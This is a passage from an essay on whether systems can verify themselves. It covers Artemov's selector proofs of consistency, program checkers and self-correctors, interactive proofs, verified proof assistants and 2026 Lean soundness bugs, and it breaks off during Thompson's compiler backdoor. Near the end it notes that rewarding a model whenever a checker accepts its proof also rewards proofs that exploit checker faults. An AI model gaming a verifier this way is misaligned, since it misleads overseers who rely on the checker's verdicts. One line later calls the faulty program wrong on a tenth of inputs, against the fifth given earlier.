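The easiest example uses a system *U* that is stronger than PA and built in stages. The first stage adds Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, the next adds the consistency statement for the result, and so on, and *U* contains all these axioms. Any derivation in *U* is finite, so it uses axioms only up to some stage. The consistency statement for that stage is also an axiom of *U*, and it implies that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. Artemov reports that M. Vardi asked him in 2021 what was wrong with this as a proof in *U* that *U* is consistent. He answered that nothing was. *U* still cannot prove the single sentence Con(*U*), but the argument isn't meant as a proof of that sentence.

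PA has no such axioms, so its selector has to do more work. It would be simplest to argue that every line of a derivation is true and that 0 = 1 is not. Tarski's theorem prevents PA from defining truth for all its sentences, but PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation *D*, the selector therefore proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a level high enough to cover every line of *D*, and writes down the definition of truth for that level.
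2. It uses *D* itself to prove all the lines of *D*, and from this proves that they are true in the sense of the definition.
3. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true in that sense.
4. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of *D*.

Each step is a mechanical operation on text, and PA can prove that the operation always produces a correctly formed proof. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method to ZF. Its selector identifies the finitely many axioms used in a derivation and relies on a proof that those axioms are consistent.

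This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because no finite set of axioms is enough for all the selector's proofs. More complex derivations need higher levels of truth, which need more of PA's induction axioms. Artemov calls such a selector proof non-compact. The logician Elijah Gadsby observed that if a single finite set of axioms were enough, PA could combine the separate proofs into a proof of Con(PA). Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency.

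None of this mathematics is now in dispute. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(PA), but it does prove *C*(*n*) for each number *n*, and it proves that Artemov's selector produces a proof of every *C*(*n*). People disagree about whether the last result means that PA proves its own consistency.

### The 2019 exchange and its sequel

The first objections appeared on FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Timothy Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, thought such results had long been known, since ZF was known to prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. He was not persuaded that Artemov had added any philosophical insight. Artemov (2019) replied in *Please post this version (a typo was corrected)* that the tricks were familiar but he had applied them differently. He said that a proof in PA that some axioms are consistent establishes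 nothing unless we assume PA is sound. His method starts with an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency, then formalizes it in PA to confirm that it uses no outside assumptions.

The philosopher Riki Heck disputed Artemov's reason for rejecting Con(PA). PA's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers, but they also hold in larger structures with "nonstandard" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, a nonstandard number satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't correspond to any finite proof. Artemov infers that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency. Heck (2019), in a reply also titled *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, answers that a sentence's meaning depends on the ordinary numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. The usual formula for Goldbach's conjecture can also be interpreted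 in a nonstandard structure, and nobody thinks this makes it a bad formulation of the conjecture.

Heck seems right about the meaning of Con(PA), but Artemov's case doesn't depend entirely on that. Even if Con(PA) is a good way to state consistency, PA's failure to prove it leaves open whether PA can establish consistency in some other form.

Heck also doubted at first that PA could carry out the argument. Heck (2019) pointed out in *Provability of Consistency* that the argument needs a different definition of truth for each level of complexity, and PA has no single definition that covers every level. The selector avoids this problem because it only writes the appropriate definition into each proof, so PA has to reason only about the resulting text. Eight days later, Heck accepted that PA proves the result but raised a more serious objection, which Artemov (2019) quotes in *Notes on "Artemov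 Consistency"*.

Heck's target was the statement "for every *n*, *T* proves *C*(*n*)", where *C*(*n*) is now about proofs in *T*. A fairly weak part of PA can prove this for *every* system *T* that contains basic arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. In the proof, if *T* is consistent, no *n* is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*, and *T* can prove this for each *n* by calculation. If *T* is inconsistent, it proves everything, including *C*(*n*).

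Heck compared this to a notion of consistency based on J. Barkley Rosser's work. A proof of a sentence is a Rosser proof if no proof with a smaller code proves the sentence's negation. Many systems can show that they have no Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because a proof that 0 ≠ 1 has a small code. Some inconsistent systems pass this test too. Grobner gives an even simpler trick, which redefines "provable" as "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1". PA can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, but we learn nothing from this about whether PA is consistent.

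Artemov answered that the statement Heck analyzed was not his proposal, and that his own paper had criticized it. Heck (2019) replied, in a note also titled *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, that Artemov's proof is just an informal proof of an informal version of that statement.

The two cases in Heck's argument can be turned into a selector. It tests whether *n* is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation that shows this. If so, it derives *C*(*n*) from the contradiction. Artemov acknowledges that this contrived selector meets the formal definition, but denies that it proves consistency, because in the second case it produces a fake proof. His own selector comes from a real argument about why derivations do not lead to contradictions. He says that deciding which arguments are real requires judgment, but so does the usual interpretation of Gödel's theorem, since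 we need judgment to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's version.

This is a fair reply to the charge that he relies on informal judgment, but the two selectors are more alike than it suggests. Each produces a proof of *C*(*n*) for every *n*. Artemov's selector therefore couldn't reject any derivation if it were used as a checker. Even if a derivation in PA ended in 0 = 1, the selector would use that derivation to prove that 0 = 1 is true, then prove that 0 = 1 is not true, and conclude that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

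Without taking a side, Gadsby (2025) shows in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that a system *T* has a selector proof that a system *W* is consistent precisely when *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *W* is consistent". If *W* is *T* itself, this condition holds trivially. Gadsby adds that the selectors this general result supplies are of the contrived kind. The result also implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA) added, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each noticed in 2019.

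Adopting Artemov's standard would also change how we describe several famous results. The Paris–Harrington principle, a true statement about finite sets, is a standard example of something PA cannot prove, but Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof of it. Artemov welcomes such examples and says that mathematicians already accept selector proofs without naming them. For instance, they say PA proves complete induction, although this is an infinite series of theorems, one for each formula. That is a good point about usage, but complete induction, unlike consistency, cannot be written as one sentence of PA.

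### What the selector offers a doubter

In his 2026 survey, Artemov addresses the objection that an inconsistent system would also prove its own consistency. He replies that the ordinary mathematical argument comes first and would fail if the system were inconsistent. The formal version then shows that the argument used no assumptions from outside the system. The formal version is also finite, and an independent proof checker can examine it, so he thinks trusting infinitely many derivations reduces to trusting one certificate.

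However, the ordinary argument uses PA's axioms, including induction, so someone who suspects that those axioms lead to a contradiction has no reason to accept it. A checker can confirm only that the certificate follows the rules. Artemov had conceded something similar in 2024, when he wrote that the value of a system's proof of its own consistency depends on how much we already trust the system. His approach is for people who already trust PA. They can justify their belief that it is consistent without adopting any new principle or appealing to an endless series of stronger systems.

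Artemov also thinks that his result undercuts Lucas and Penrose and removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The first claim depends on accepting a selector proof as a proof of consistency. The older reply to Lucas and Penrose, that people are not known to be consistent, does not depend on this. As for the second claim, a machine never needed Con(*T*) to check its individual proofs. The barrier that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described concerns inferring "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe", for actions nobody has examined yet. Grobner notes that selector proofs do not justify this inference, so an agent that uses PA is no closer to approving a successor that also uses PA.

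## The view that programs can test programs, including themselves

An agent that cannot prove a general principle about its successor's reasoning can still check the successor's results one at a time. Many computer scientists regard this as the practical answer to the impossibility arguments. Programs have been finding mistakes in other programs since the 1970s, and some methods use a program's own answers to find and even correct its mistakes.

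### HACKER and the tower of blocks

Gerald Sussman of MIT designed HACKER to write programs and then debug them. The programs moved toy blocks with a simulated hand, which could lift one block at a time and only if nothing was on top of that block. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, explains how HACKER handles a request for a tower with block A on B and B on C.

HACKER starts with the obvious program, which puts A on B and then B on C. The program also marks each result as protected once it is achieved, so that a later step that would undo it causes an error. The first step works, but the second needs B's top to be clear, so the program tries to move A to the table and triggers an error. HACKER traces the error back through the steps that led to it and finds that the order of the two goals forced all of them. It swaps the goals, and the new program builds the tower from the bottom up.

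Sussman had not yet coded the debugging part when he wrote this report. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), the thesis he finished that August, presents HACKER as a system that improves with practice. HACKER keeps an "Answer Library" of the procedures it has written and writes a new one when none of them applies.

Sussman calls the repaired tower program correct, but it does not work from every starting position. Suppose C starts on top of A, with B on the table. The program puts B on C, but to clear A it must then move C, which means taking B off again and violating the protection. Swapping the goals back doesn't help, because A then ends up on B too early. The solution is to move C to the table first. Planning researchers still call this problem the Sussman anomaly. HACKER can detect such a failure when it happens, but a successful run from one position is little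 evidence that the program works from others.

### Program checkers

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, which gives a guarantee without requiring a proof about the whole program. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes it as a compromise between verification, which is hard, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

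Suppose a program *P* is meant to compute a function *f*, and we want to know whether its answer for one input, *x*, is right. A checker can run *P* on *x* and on any other inputs, and it can make random choices. It must meet two conditions:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer for *x*, except with some small probability.
- If *P*'s answer for *x* is wrong, the checker rejects it, except with some small probability.

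The user decides how small these probabilities should be. If *P* is right about *x* but wrong about something else, the checker may accept or reject, since a rejection still reveals a real fault in *P*. Not counting the time *P* takes, the checker must run faster than any program that computes *f*, which prevents it from computing *f* again, perhaps with the same mistake.

Running *P* on other inputs is useful when we can't confirm its answer directly. Suppose *P* decides whether two road maps, G and H, show the same network with the towns renamed. If *P* answers that they do not, the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, renames the towns on that map at random, and asks *P* whether the result shows the same network as G. If the networks are different, a correct program answers yes whenever the coin chose G and no whenever it chose H. If they are the same, the renamed map gives no information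 about which map the coin chose, so *P*'s answer matches the choice only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong answer has passed every round is less than one in a million. If *P* instead answers that the networks are the same, the checker can use further questions to work out which town corresponds to which, then compare the maps road by road.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

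Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a particularly simple check of this kind in the 1970s, which tests whether a matrix *C* is the product of two other matrices, *A* and *B*. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each of these products takes a million multiplications, so a trial takes about 3 million.

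Here is a small case in which a program has got one entry of the product wrong:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    AB = 19 22    C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8         43 50        43 51
```

There are four possible columns, and two of them expose the error:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
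| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

At least half of the possible columns *r* expose the error, however large the matrices are. Suppose the entry in row *i* and column *j* of *C* is wrong by *d*. We can group the possible columns into pairs that differ only in their *j*th number. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* in row *i* by *d*, so the difference can't be zero for both members of a pair, and at least one of them exposes the error.

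The test never rejects a correct product. A wrong product passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and all 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of what the schoolbook method needs.

The guarantee holds for every wrong matrix, including one designed to fool the test, as long as *r* is chosen after *C* is fixed. A program given *r* in advance could put its errors where multiplying by *r* would not reveal them.

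### Testing and correcting a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test and correct a program by using the program itself. Warmbrand (2003) explains their method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The simplest version is for linear functions, which satisfy *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

For example, let *f* multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep only the last two digits. Then *f*(34) is 38, because 7 × 34 = 238. We also keep only the last two digits whenever we add or subtract. Suppose a program *P* computes *f* correctly except that it returns 0 for every input from 30 to 39. If we run *P* on 34, it returns 0 every time.

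To correct it, we choose a random number *r* and compute *P*(34 + *r*) − *P*(*r*). Because *f* is linear, this equals *f*(34) if both of *P*'s answers are right:

- If *r* is 58, the program gives 44 for 92 and 6 for 58. The difference is 38, which is right.
- If *r* is 3, the program gives 0 for 37 and 21 for 3. The difference is −21, or 79 once we add 100, which is wrong.

Ten values of *r* fail because *r* is between 30 and 39, and another ten fail because 34 + *r* is. The other 80 values give the right answer. If we make 15 independent trials and take the most common result, we get the right answer more than 99.5% of the time, even though the program always gets this input wrong.

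The same reasoning gives the general bound. If *P* is wrong on a fraction *ε* of its inputs, it is wrong on a random *r* with probability *ε*. It is wrong on *x* + *r* with the same probability, because *x* + *r* is also equally likely to be any input. A trial therefore goes wrong with probability at most 2*ε*. In Warmbrand's example, *ε* is a fifth, so a trial goes wrong at most two fifths of the time, and enough repetition makes the most common answer as reliable as we like. The argument fails when *ε* reaches a quarter, because wrong trials might then be as common as right ones.

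We therefore need to know that *P* is right most of the time. The self-tester starts by choosing random pairs of inputs and checking whether *P*(*x* + *y*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*). This is not enough, since a program that always returns 0 or one that multiplies by 9 would also pass. A second test checks whether *P*(*z* + 1) = *P*(*z*) + 7 for random values of *z*. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that rarely fails either test agrees with *f* on most inputs.

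Warmbrand gives figures for programs that multiply two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a third. The tester passes a program that is wrong on no more than 1 in 864 inputs and fails one that is wrong on 1 in 16 or more. It may do either with a program in between. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million, it needs about 18,000 trials. The corrector then needs 166 trials for each answer, calling the program four times in each. This is a lot of work for one multiplication, but the tester needs to run only once, and the same tester and corrector work for any program that computes the function. Comparing *P* with a second program would be simpler, but Warmbrand points out that both may contain the same mistake.

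The method relies on code separate from *P* to choose the random numbers, add, subtract and compare, and that code has to be right. We also need to know that *f* is linear and that *f*(1) is 7.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

A checker has less to do if the program supplies a certificate. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest number that divides both, is 53. A program can certify this answer with two whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, here 1 and −1, because

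1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The checker confirms that 212 − 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159, so 53 is a common divisor. No common divisor is greater, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53.

Both parts of the check are necessary. If the program returned 51, the divisions would leave remainders. If it returned 1, the divisions would work, but no coefficients could satisfy the equation, because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The checker therefore never accepts a wrong answer, and it needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

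Some answers have no known certificate short enough to check quickly. An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a series of questions and answers. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover, which may be far more powerful and may give false answers. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The road map test becomes an interactive proof if we replace the program with a prover that cannot see the coin.

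In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that any yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast verifier, even if solving the problem takes an enormous amount of time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game that ends after a limited number of moves. The theorem places no practical limit on the prover's work, so later research has looked for proofs in which the prover is also reasonably fast.

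### Models that prove their answers

A user can't tell from a language model's average benchmark score whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program, and people prove in advance that it rarely or never accepts a wrong answer.

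They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using small models with 6.3 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models had to give the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, followed by the Bézout coefficients. The group tested the models on 1,000 pairs not in the training data.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
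| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This needs no worked examples, but it took more than a month on one graphics processor. Including intermediate steps from Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors in the training examples worked better. For example, the coefficients for 46 and 39 are −11 and 13, which are hard to produce in a single step. The models also proved more answers than they could have using only as many steps as they saw in training.

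The model trained only on answers was right most often, but its users could not have identified the 0.2% of answers that were wrong. The model trained with intermediate steps got 1.4% wrong, but the verifier rejected all of those. It also rejected the 2.6% of answers that were right but came without a valid proof. It accepted the remaining 96%, all of which were right.

Amit and colleagues report that training on verifier feedback has since become common for large language models, usually under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". This can make a model more accurate, but even after such training, an answer has a guarantee only if the verifier is run on it.

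Their method also needs a separate model and a human-written verifier for each skill. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies trained verifiers and contrasts them with fixed ones like these. A trained verifier might handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier, but we would usually have no proof that it rejects all wrong answers, so we would have to measure how often it accepts them.

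### How this bears on the impossibility arguments

These checkers do not need free will. They pick at random which checks to run, and arithmetic determines the results. Freivalds' test, for example, accepts a correct matrix product whichever vector it draws. The random choices can have physical causes, as long as they are independent of where the program's errors are.

The self-corrector also answers Glassen's claim that people whose judgments are unreliable could never check anything. The program in the example is wrong on a tenth of its inputs, yet we can still use it to correct those answers. Its case differs from that of Sam, the student whose judgments all came from a machine, because Sam's machine also controlled every attempt to re-examine a judgment, whereas *P* does not choose the random inputs or compare the results. Running the same process again can therefore help check its answers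 if something else chooses the inputs.

The checkers do not need understanding in Searle's sense either, just as the man in his room did not need it to check a formal proof. But Kripke's point still holds. A program that multiplies by 9 passes the linearity test, and we can call it faulty only because someone specified multiplication by 7.

Turing's theorem does not apply to these checkers because they solve an easier problem. Whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B* is always decidable, and Freivalds' test only reduces the computation needed to find out. The `contrary` program defeated its checker by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicted. A program that multiplies matrices could also contain a copy of Freivalds' test, but it could not use the copy to fool the test, because it must output *C* before the test picks its random column.

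Because the halting problem is unsolvable, some programs run forever but have no certificate that would prove this to a sound checker. If every program that runs forever had such a certificate, we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible certificates. Eventually, either the program would stop or we would find its certificate.

Interactive proofs also count against Ewert's view that a system can vouch only for something weaker than itself, because they let a weak verifier check a strong prover. The verifier doesn't establish that the prover is reliable in general, but it can reject a false answer to a question it couldn't answer alone. It also doesn't need to prove its own reflection principle, because people can prove the verifier sound with an ordinary mathematical argument, like the one above for Freivalds' test. Whether the code implements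 the verifier correctly is a separate question.

### Where the methods stop

Each method relies on some special structure in the problem. The self-corrector needs a way to express the answer for one input in terms of answers for random ones. Warmbrand lists several functions that allow this, including integer, polynomial and matrix multiplication, but most programs compute less regular functions. Certificates can also cover only part of a claim. If a program proposes a route through 50 cities, we can easily check its length and that it visits every city. But nobody knows a general way to prove, with a short certificate that can be checked quickly, that no shorter route exists.

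The methods also need an exact specification, but human judgment is the only standard for much of what people ask language models to do. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study interactive proofs for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert or a database. They want the verifier to consult this source far less often than the prover does. They cite a proof that this is impossible for computations in general, because the result may depend on every answer from the source, and the verifier would then have to check them all.

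They show that it is possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same despite errors in any 1% of them. To change the result, a prover would have to falsify more than 100 judgments, and checking 500 at random would expose at least one false judgment more than 99% of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated, because the prover must also show that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

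Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as an example of something that is too much work for a person to check in full. They think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgments, which are error-prone anyway, and suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with honest mistakes. But if one bad clause is enough to ruin a contract, a prover needs to falsify only the answers about that clause, a tiny fraction of the total, so random checks will probably miss them.

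Certifying how a model behaves on average is easier. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a company that claims, for example, that 2% of its model's answers are harmful. For an auditor to distinguish errors in this figure that differ by one percentage point, the company has to evaluate on the order of 10,000 answers, but the auditor only on the order of 100. The company and the auditor may judge some answers differently, as long as their average disagreement is less than half a percentage point.

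A certificate of this kind does not show whether any particular answer is harmful. If the audit uses artificially generated questions, the certificate applies only to questions of that kind, unless someone separately shows that they resemble real ones. Small differences between generated and real questions can matter a great deal for small groups. If the two differ by 1% overall, and a group accounts for 5% of the generated questions, the bound that Couteau and colleagues give allows the true rate for that group to differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The certificate also covers only the version of the model the auditor examined, so the company needs a new certificate after every update.

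## Who checks the checker

Freivalds' test, like any method of checking a program's answers, relies on correct code. A second program could check that code, but that program would have to be correct too, which begins the regress that Glassen and Reason described.

One way to end the regress would be to have the checker examine itself. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought this useless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he said that using reason to show that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar will both say yes. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar comparison in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

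Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considered someone who tries to show that their eyesight is reliable by listing times it was right, such as when there seemed to be a cup on the table and there was one. If they know about the cup only from looking, they are already relying on their eyesight. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if eyesight really is reliable, because people don't have to prove that it is before they can learn from it. But someone who trusts a crystal ball could draw up an equally impressive list by consulting the ball, so the argument can't help anyone who is unsure which source to trust.

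People face this limit too. Alston held that they cannot show that any of their basic sources of belief is reliable without using this kind of circular argument. A mathematician who doubts their own reasoning can reread a proof, but has to rely on that same reasoning to check it.

Still, some self-checks are more useful than others. Reid's question is useless because a liar and an honest man give the same answer. But a liar who is asked where he was on Tuesday, and asked again a month later, may contradict himself. The linearity test worked the same way, since a faulty program could fail it by giving inconsistent answers. A second copy of the newspaper can also reveal a smudge in the first. A checker can therefore find some of its own faults, but passing its own test is weak evidence if the fault that should cause a failure could also hide it.

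### Small kernels and second checkers

Engineers shorten the regress by making the part that needs checking small. HOL Light, a proof assistant that John Harrison wrote, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", which it does by applying ten basic rules. One rule takes the theorems *p* = *q* and *p* and returns the theorem *q*. Anyone can write a program that searches for proofs by calling these rules thousands of times. *HOL Light*, an overview of the system, explains that people can therefore extend it without compromising its soundness.

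The programming language also has to enforce this arrangement. HOL Light is written in OCaml, which used to let programs change a piece of text after creating it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) points out that someone could use this to change what a theorem stated, so OCaml was part of the trusted base even though it contained no rules of logic.

Another precaution is to check the finished proof again with a different program. Lean can export a proof to a file for this purpose, and independent checkers include nanoda, written in the language Rust, and Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean. According to the paper *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's checker takes 20% to 50% longer than Lean's official kernel and can check its own source code and all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

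The value of a second checker depends on how much it differs from the first. Carneiro made Lean4Lean follow the official kernel closely, so that a proof about one would be strong evidence about the other. Most of the bugs and peculiarities he found while doing this were in both programs. A checker written from scratch would be less likely to share the kernel's bugs, but a proof that it was correct would be weaker evidence about the kernel.

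### Proving a prover correct

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) uses the theorem prover HOL Light to prove that HOL Light's own rules are sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the full system cannot prove itself sound unless it is inconsistent, so the paper changes the axioms in two ways. First, it removes the axiom that there are infinitely many objects and uses the full system to prove the weakened one sound. Second, it adds an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets and uses this stronger system to prove the original one sound.

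Neither proof would reassure someone who doubted HOL Light's logic altogether. But people who trust the logic may still worry that a programmer left out a condition on one of the rules, and such a mistake would probably have made the proof fail.

Harrison described his model of the kernel as imperfect but quite detailed. It was a translation of the OCaml code into logic that left out the rules for introducing definitions. *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that nobody had verified this translation, which was not entirely straightforward. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the missing rules and proved the soundness of a working kernel in CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical definition.

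This work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. The theorem about Candle covers the machine code the processor executes. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* states that every fact this code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. The proof was a large project in HOL4, a related proof assistant, so Candle didn't verify itself. The proof also needs an assumption about sets that goes beyond higher-order logic. *Metamath Zero* reported in 2019 that Candle's kernel could not yet handle many of the methods used in the HOL4 proofs about CakeML's compiler.

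Jared Davis's Milawa, from 2009, came closer to verifying itself. It starts with a small checker that accepts only basic steps. Davis wrote a second checker that accepts larger steps, and used the first to prove that whenever the second accepts a statement, a proof in basic steps exists. Milawa could then switch to the second checker and use it to verify a third. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa never has to prove that statements with basic proofs are true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used the theorem prover HOL4 to prove that the whole system is sound, including the machine code that runs it.

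Two newer projects verify more complicated provers, using each prover on itself. MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to verify a checker for Rocq's own logic. Its proof of soundness assumes that computations in that logic always stop. Rocq can't be expected to prove this about itself, because such a proof would imply that Rocq is consistent. The 2024 version of *Lean4Lean* reported that MetaCoq also assumed the correctness of the guard checker, which decides whether recursive definitions stop. Earlier guard checkers had caused soundness bugs. The MetaRocq project has also found a bug in Rocq.

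Carneiro is attempting a similar but less complete verification for Lean. By 2026 he had proved parts of his checker correct. While doing so, he found an error in his earlier handwritten proof about Lean's logic and had to reclassify some of its theorems as conjectures. One of them is that an expression can have only one type, where a type is the kind of thing an expression stands for, such as a number or a proof of a particular statement. Carneiro still believes the conjectures, and there is another way to prove the logic sound. But nobody had formalized that proof either, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the description of a January 2026 POPL talk.

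The unfinished work has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, which the developers fixed. The largest remaining gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which define objects by listing the ways to build them. For example, every whole number is either 0 or one more than another whole number. The most widely publicized Lean bug of 2026 was in the kernel's handling of these types.

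### Soundness bugs in 2025 and 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that both Lean and nanoda accepted. The disproof was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains.

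Lean's kernel did not fully check the types of some parts of a definition when one inductive type appeared inside another. Nanoda did not have this bug, but a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time (Lean, 2026, notes for version 4.32.2). Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows. The developers issued a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

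Three more bugs came from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found them with the company's internal models. The notes for Lean 4.33.1, released in August, describe which checkers each bug affected:

| Fault in Lean | Found by | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checks on inductive types | Kumar | Yes, through a separate bug |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | No |
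| Failure to reject a malformed proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Yes |
| Overflow of a memory counter | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | No |

The second fault arose because the kernel, to save time, grouped expressions it had already found to be equal. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test misses some equalities. With the grouping, it could fail to recognize that *a* equals *c*, then recognize it after confirming that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*. None of these answers is false, but a carefully constructed input could make the kernel test the same pair twice while building a definition, get two different answers, and end up with a definition whose parts didn't match.

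The memory fault was outside Lean's logic, in the code that counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could make a counter overflow, so that Lean reused memory that still held something it needed. They could then use this to prove False. Another fix required a newer version of the library that Lean uses for large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

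Mistakes outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check. Another command, `native_decide`, speeds up proofs by accepting the result of compiled code, which adds the entire compiler to the trusted base.

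*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch that researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found between two versions of a text function while using GPT-5.6 to review code. When the function was given an enormous position, its logical definition returned empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the result was both empty and not empty, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The error was not in the kernel, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" showed that it relied on the compiler.

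*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) treats that summer's bugs as evidence of deep flaws in the whole approach. The bugs show that Lean's promise of "absolute correctness" was too strong. But people found and fixed them, which is hard to do for an unstated gap in a prose argument. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the three bugs that OpenAI reported required a deliberately constructed input, so they did not endanger people only checking their own ordinary work.

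In his 2006 talk, Harrison described what he called "the robust view", that bugs in provers are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. This is plausible when someone is honestly trying to prove a theorem, because they would have to hit on a bug by accident. The view is less reassuring when a machine can search for bugs. If developers train a language model by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof, they also reward any proof that exploits a fault in the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checking during training.

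The same search limits the protection that two checkers give, even if their mistakes are independent. Such checkers will rarely both accept a faulty proof by chance, but Kumar's disproof did not depend on chance. It needed one bug in each program, and the bugs could be unrelated.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

A perfect kernel could still go wrong if the compiler changed its behavior while translating its source code into machine code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the most troubling version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

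Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and then use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson imagined adding two pieces of code to such a compiler. The first recognizes the program that checks passwords and inserts a secret way in. The second recognizes the compiler's own source code and inserts both pieces into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete the additions from the source code. Anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but every new version of the compiler built with the altered one will still contain both pieces.

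Proving the source code correct would not reveal the flaw either. Nor would recompiling the compiler with itself, because that does not provide an independent check.

David Wheeler's answer, which he presented in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is to bring in a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler and *s* its source code. We first confirm that *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*. Then we use an independent compiler, *T*:

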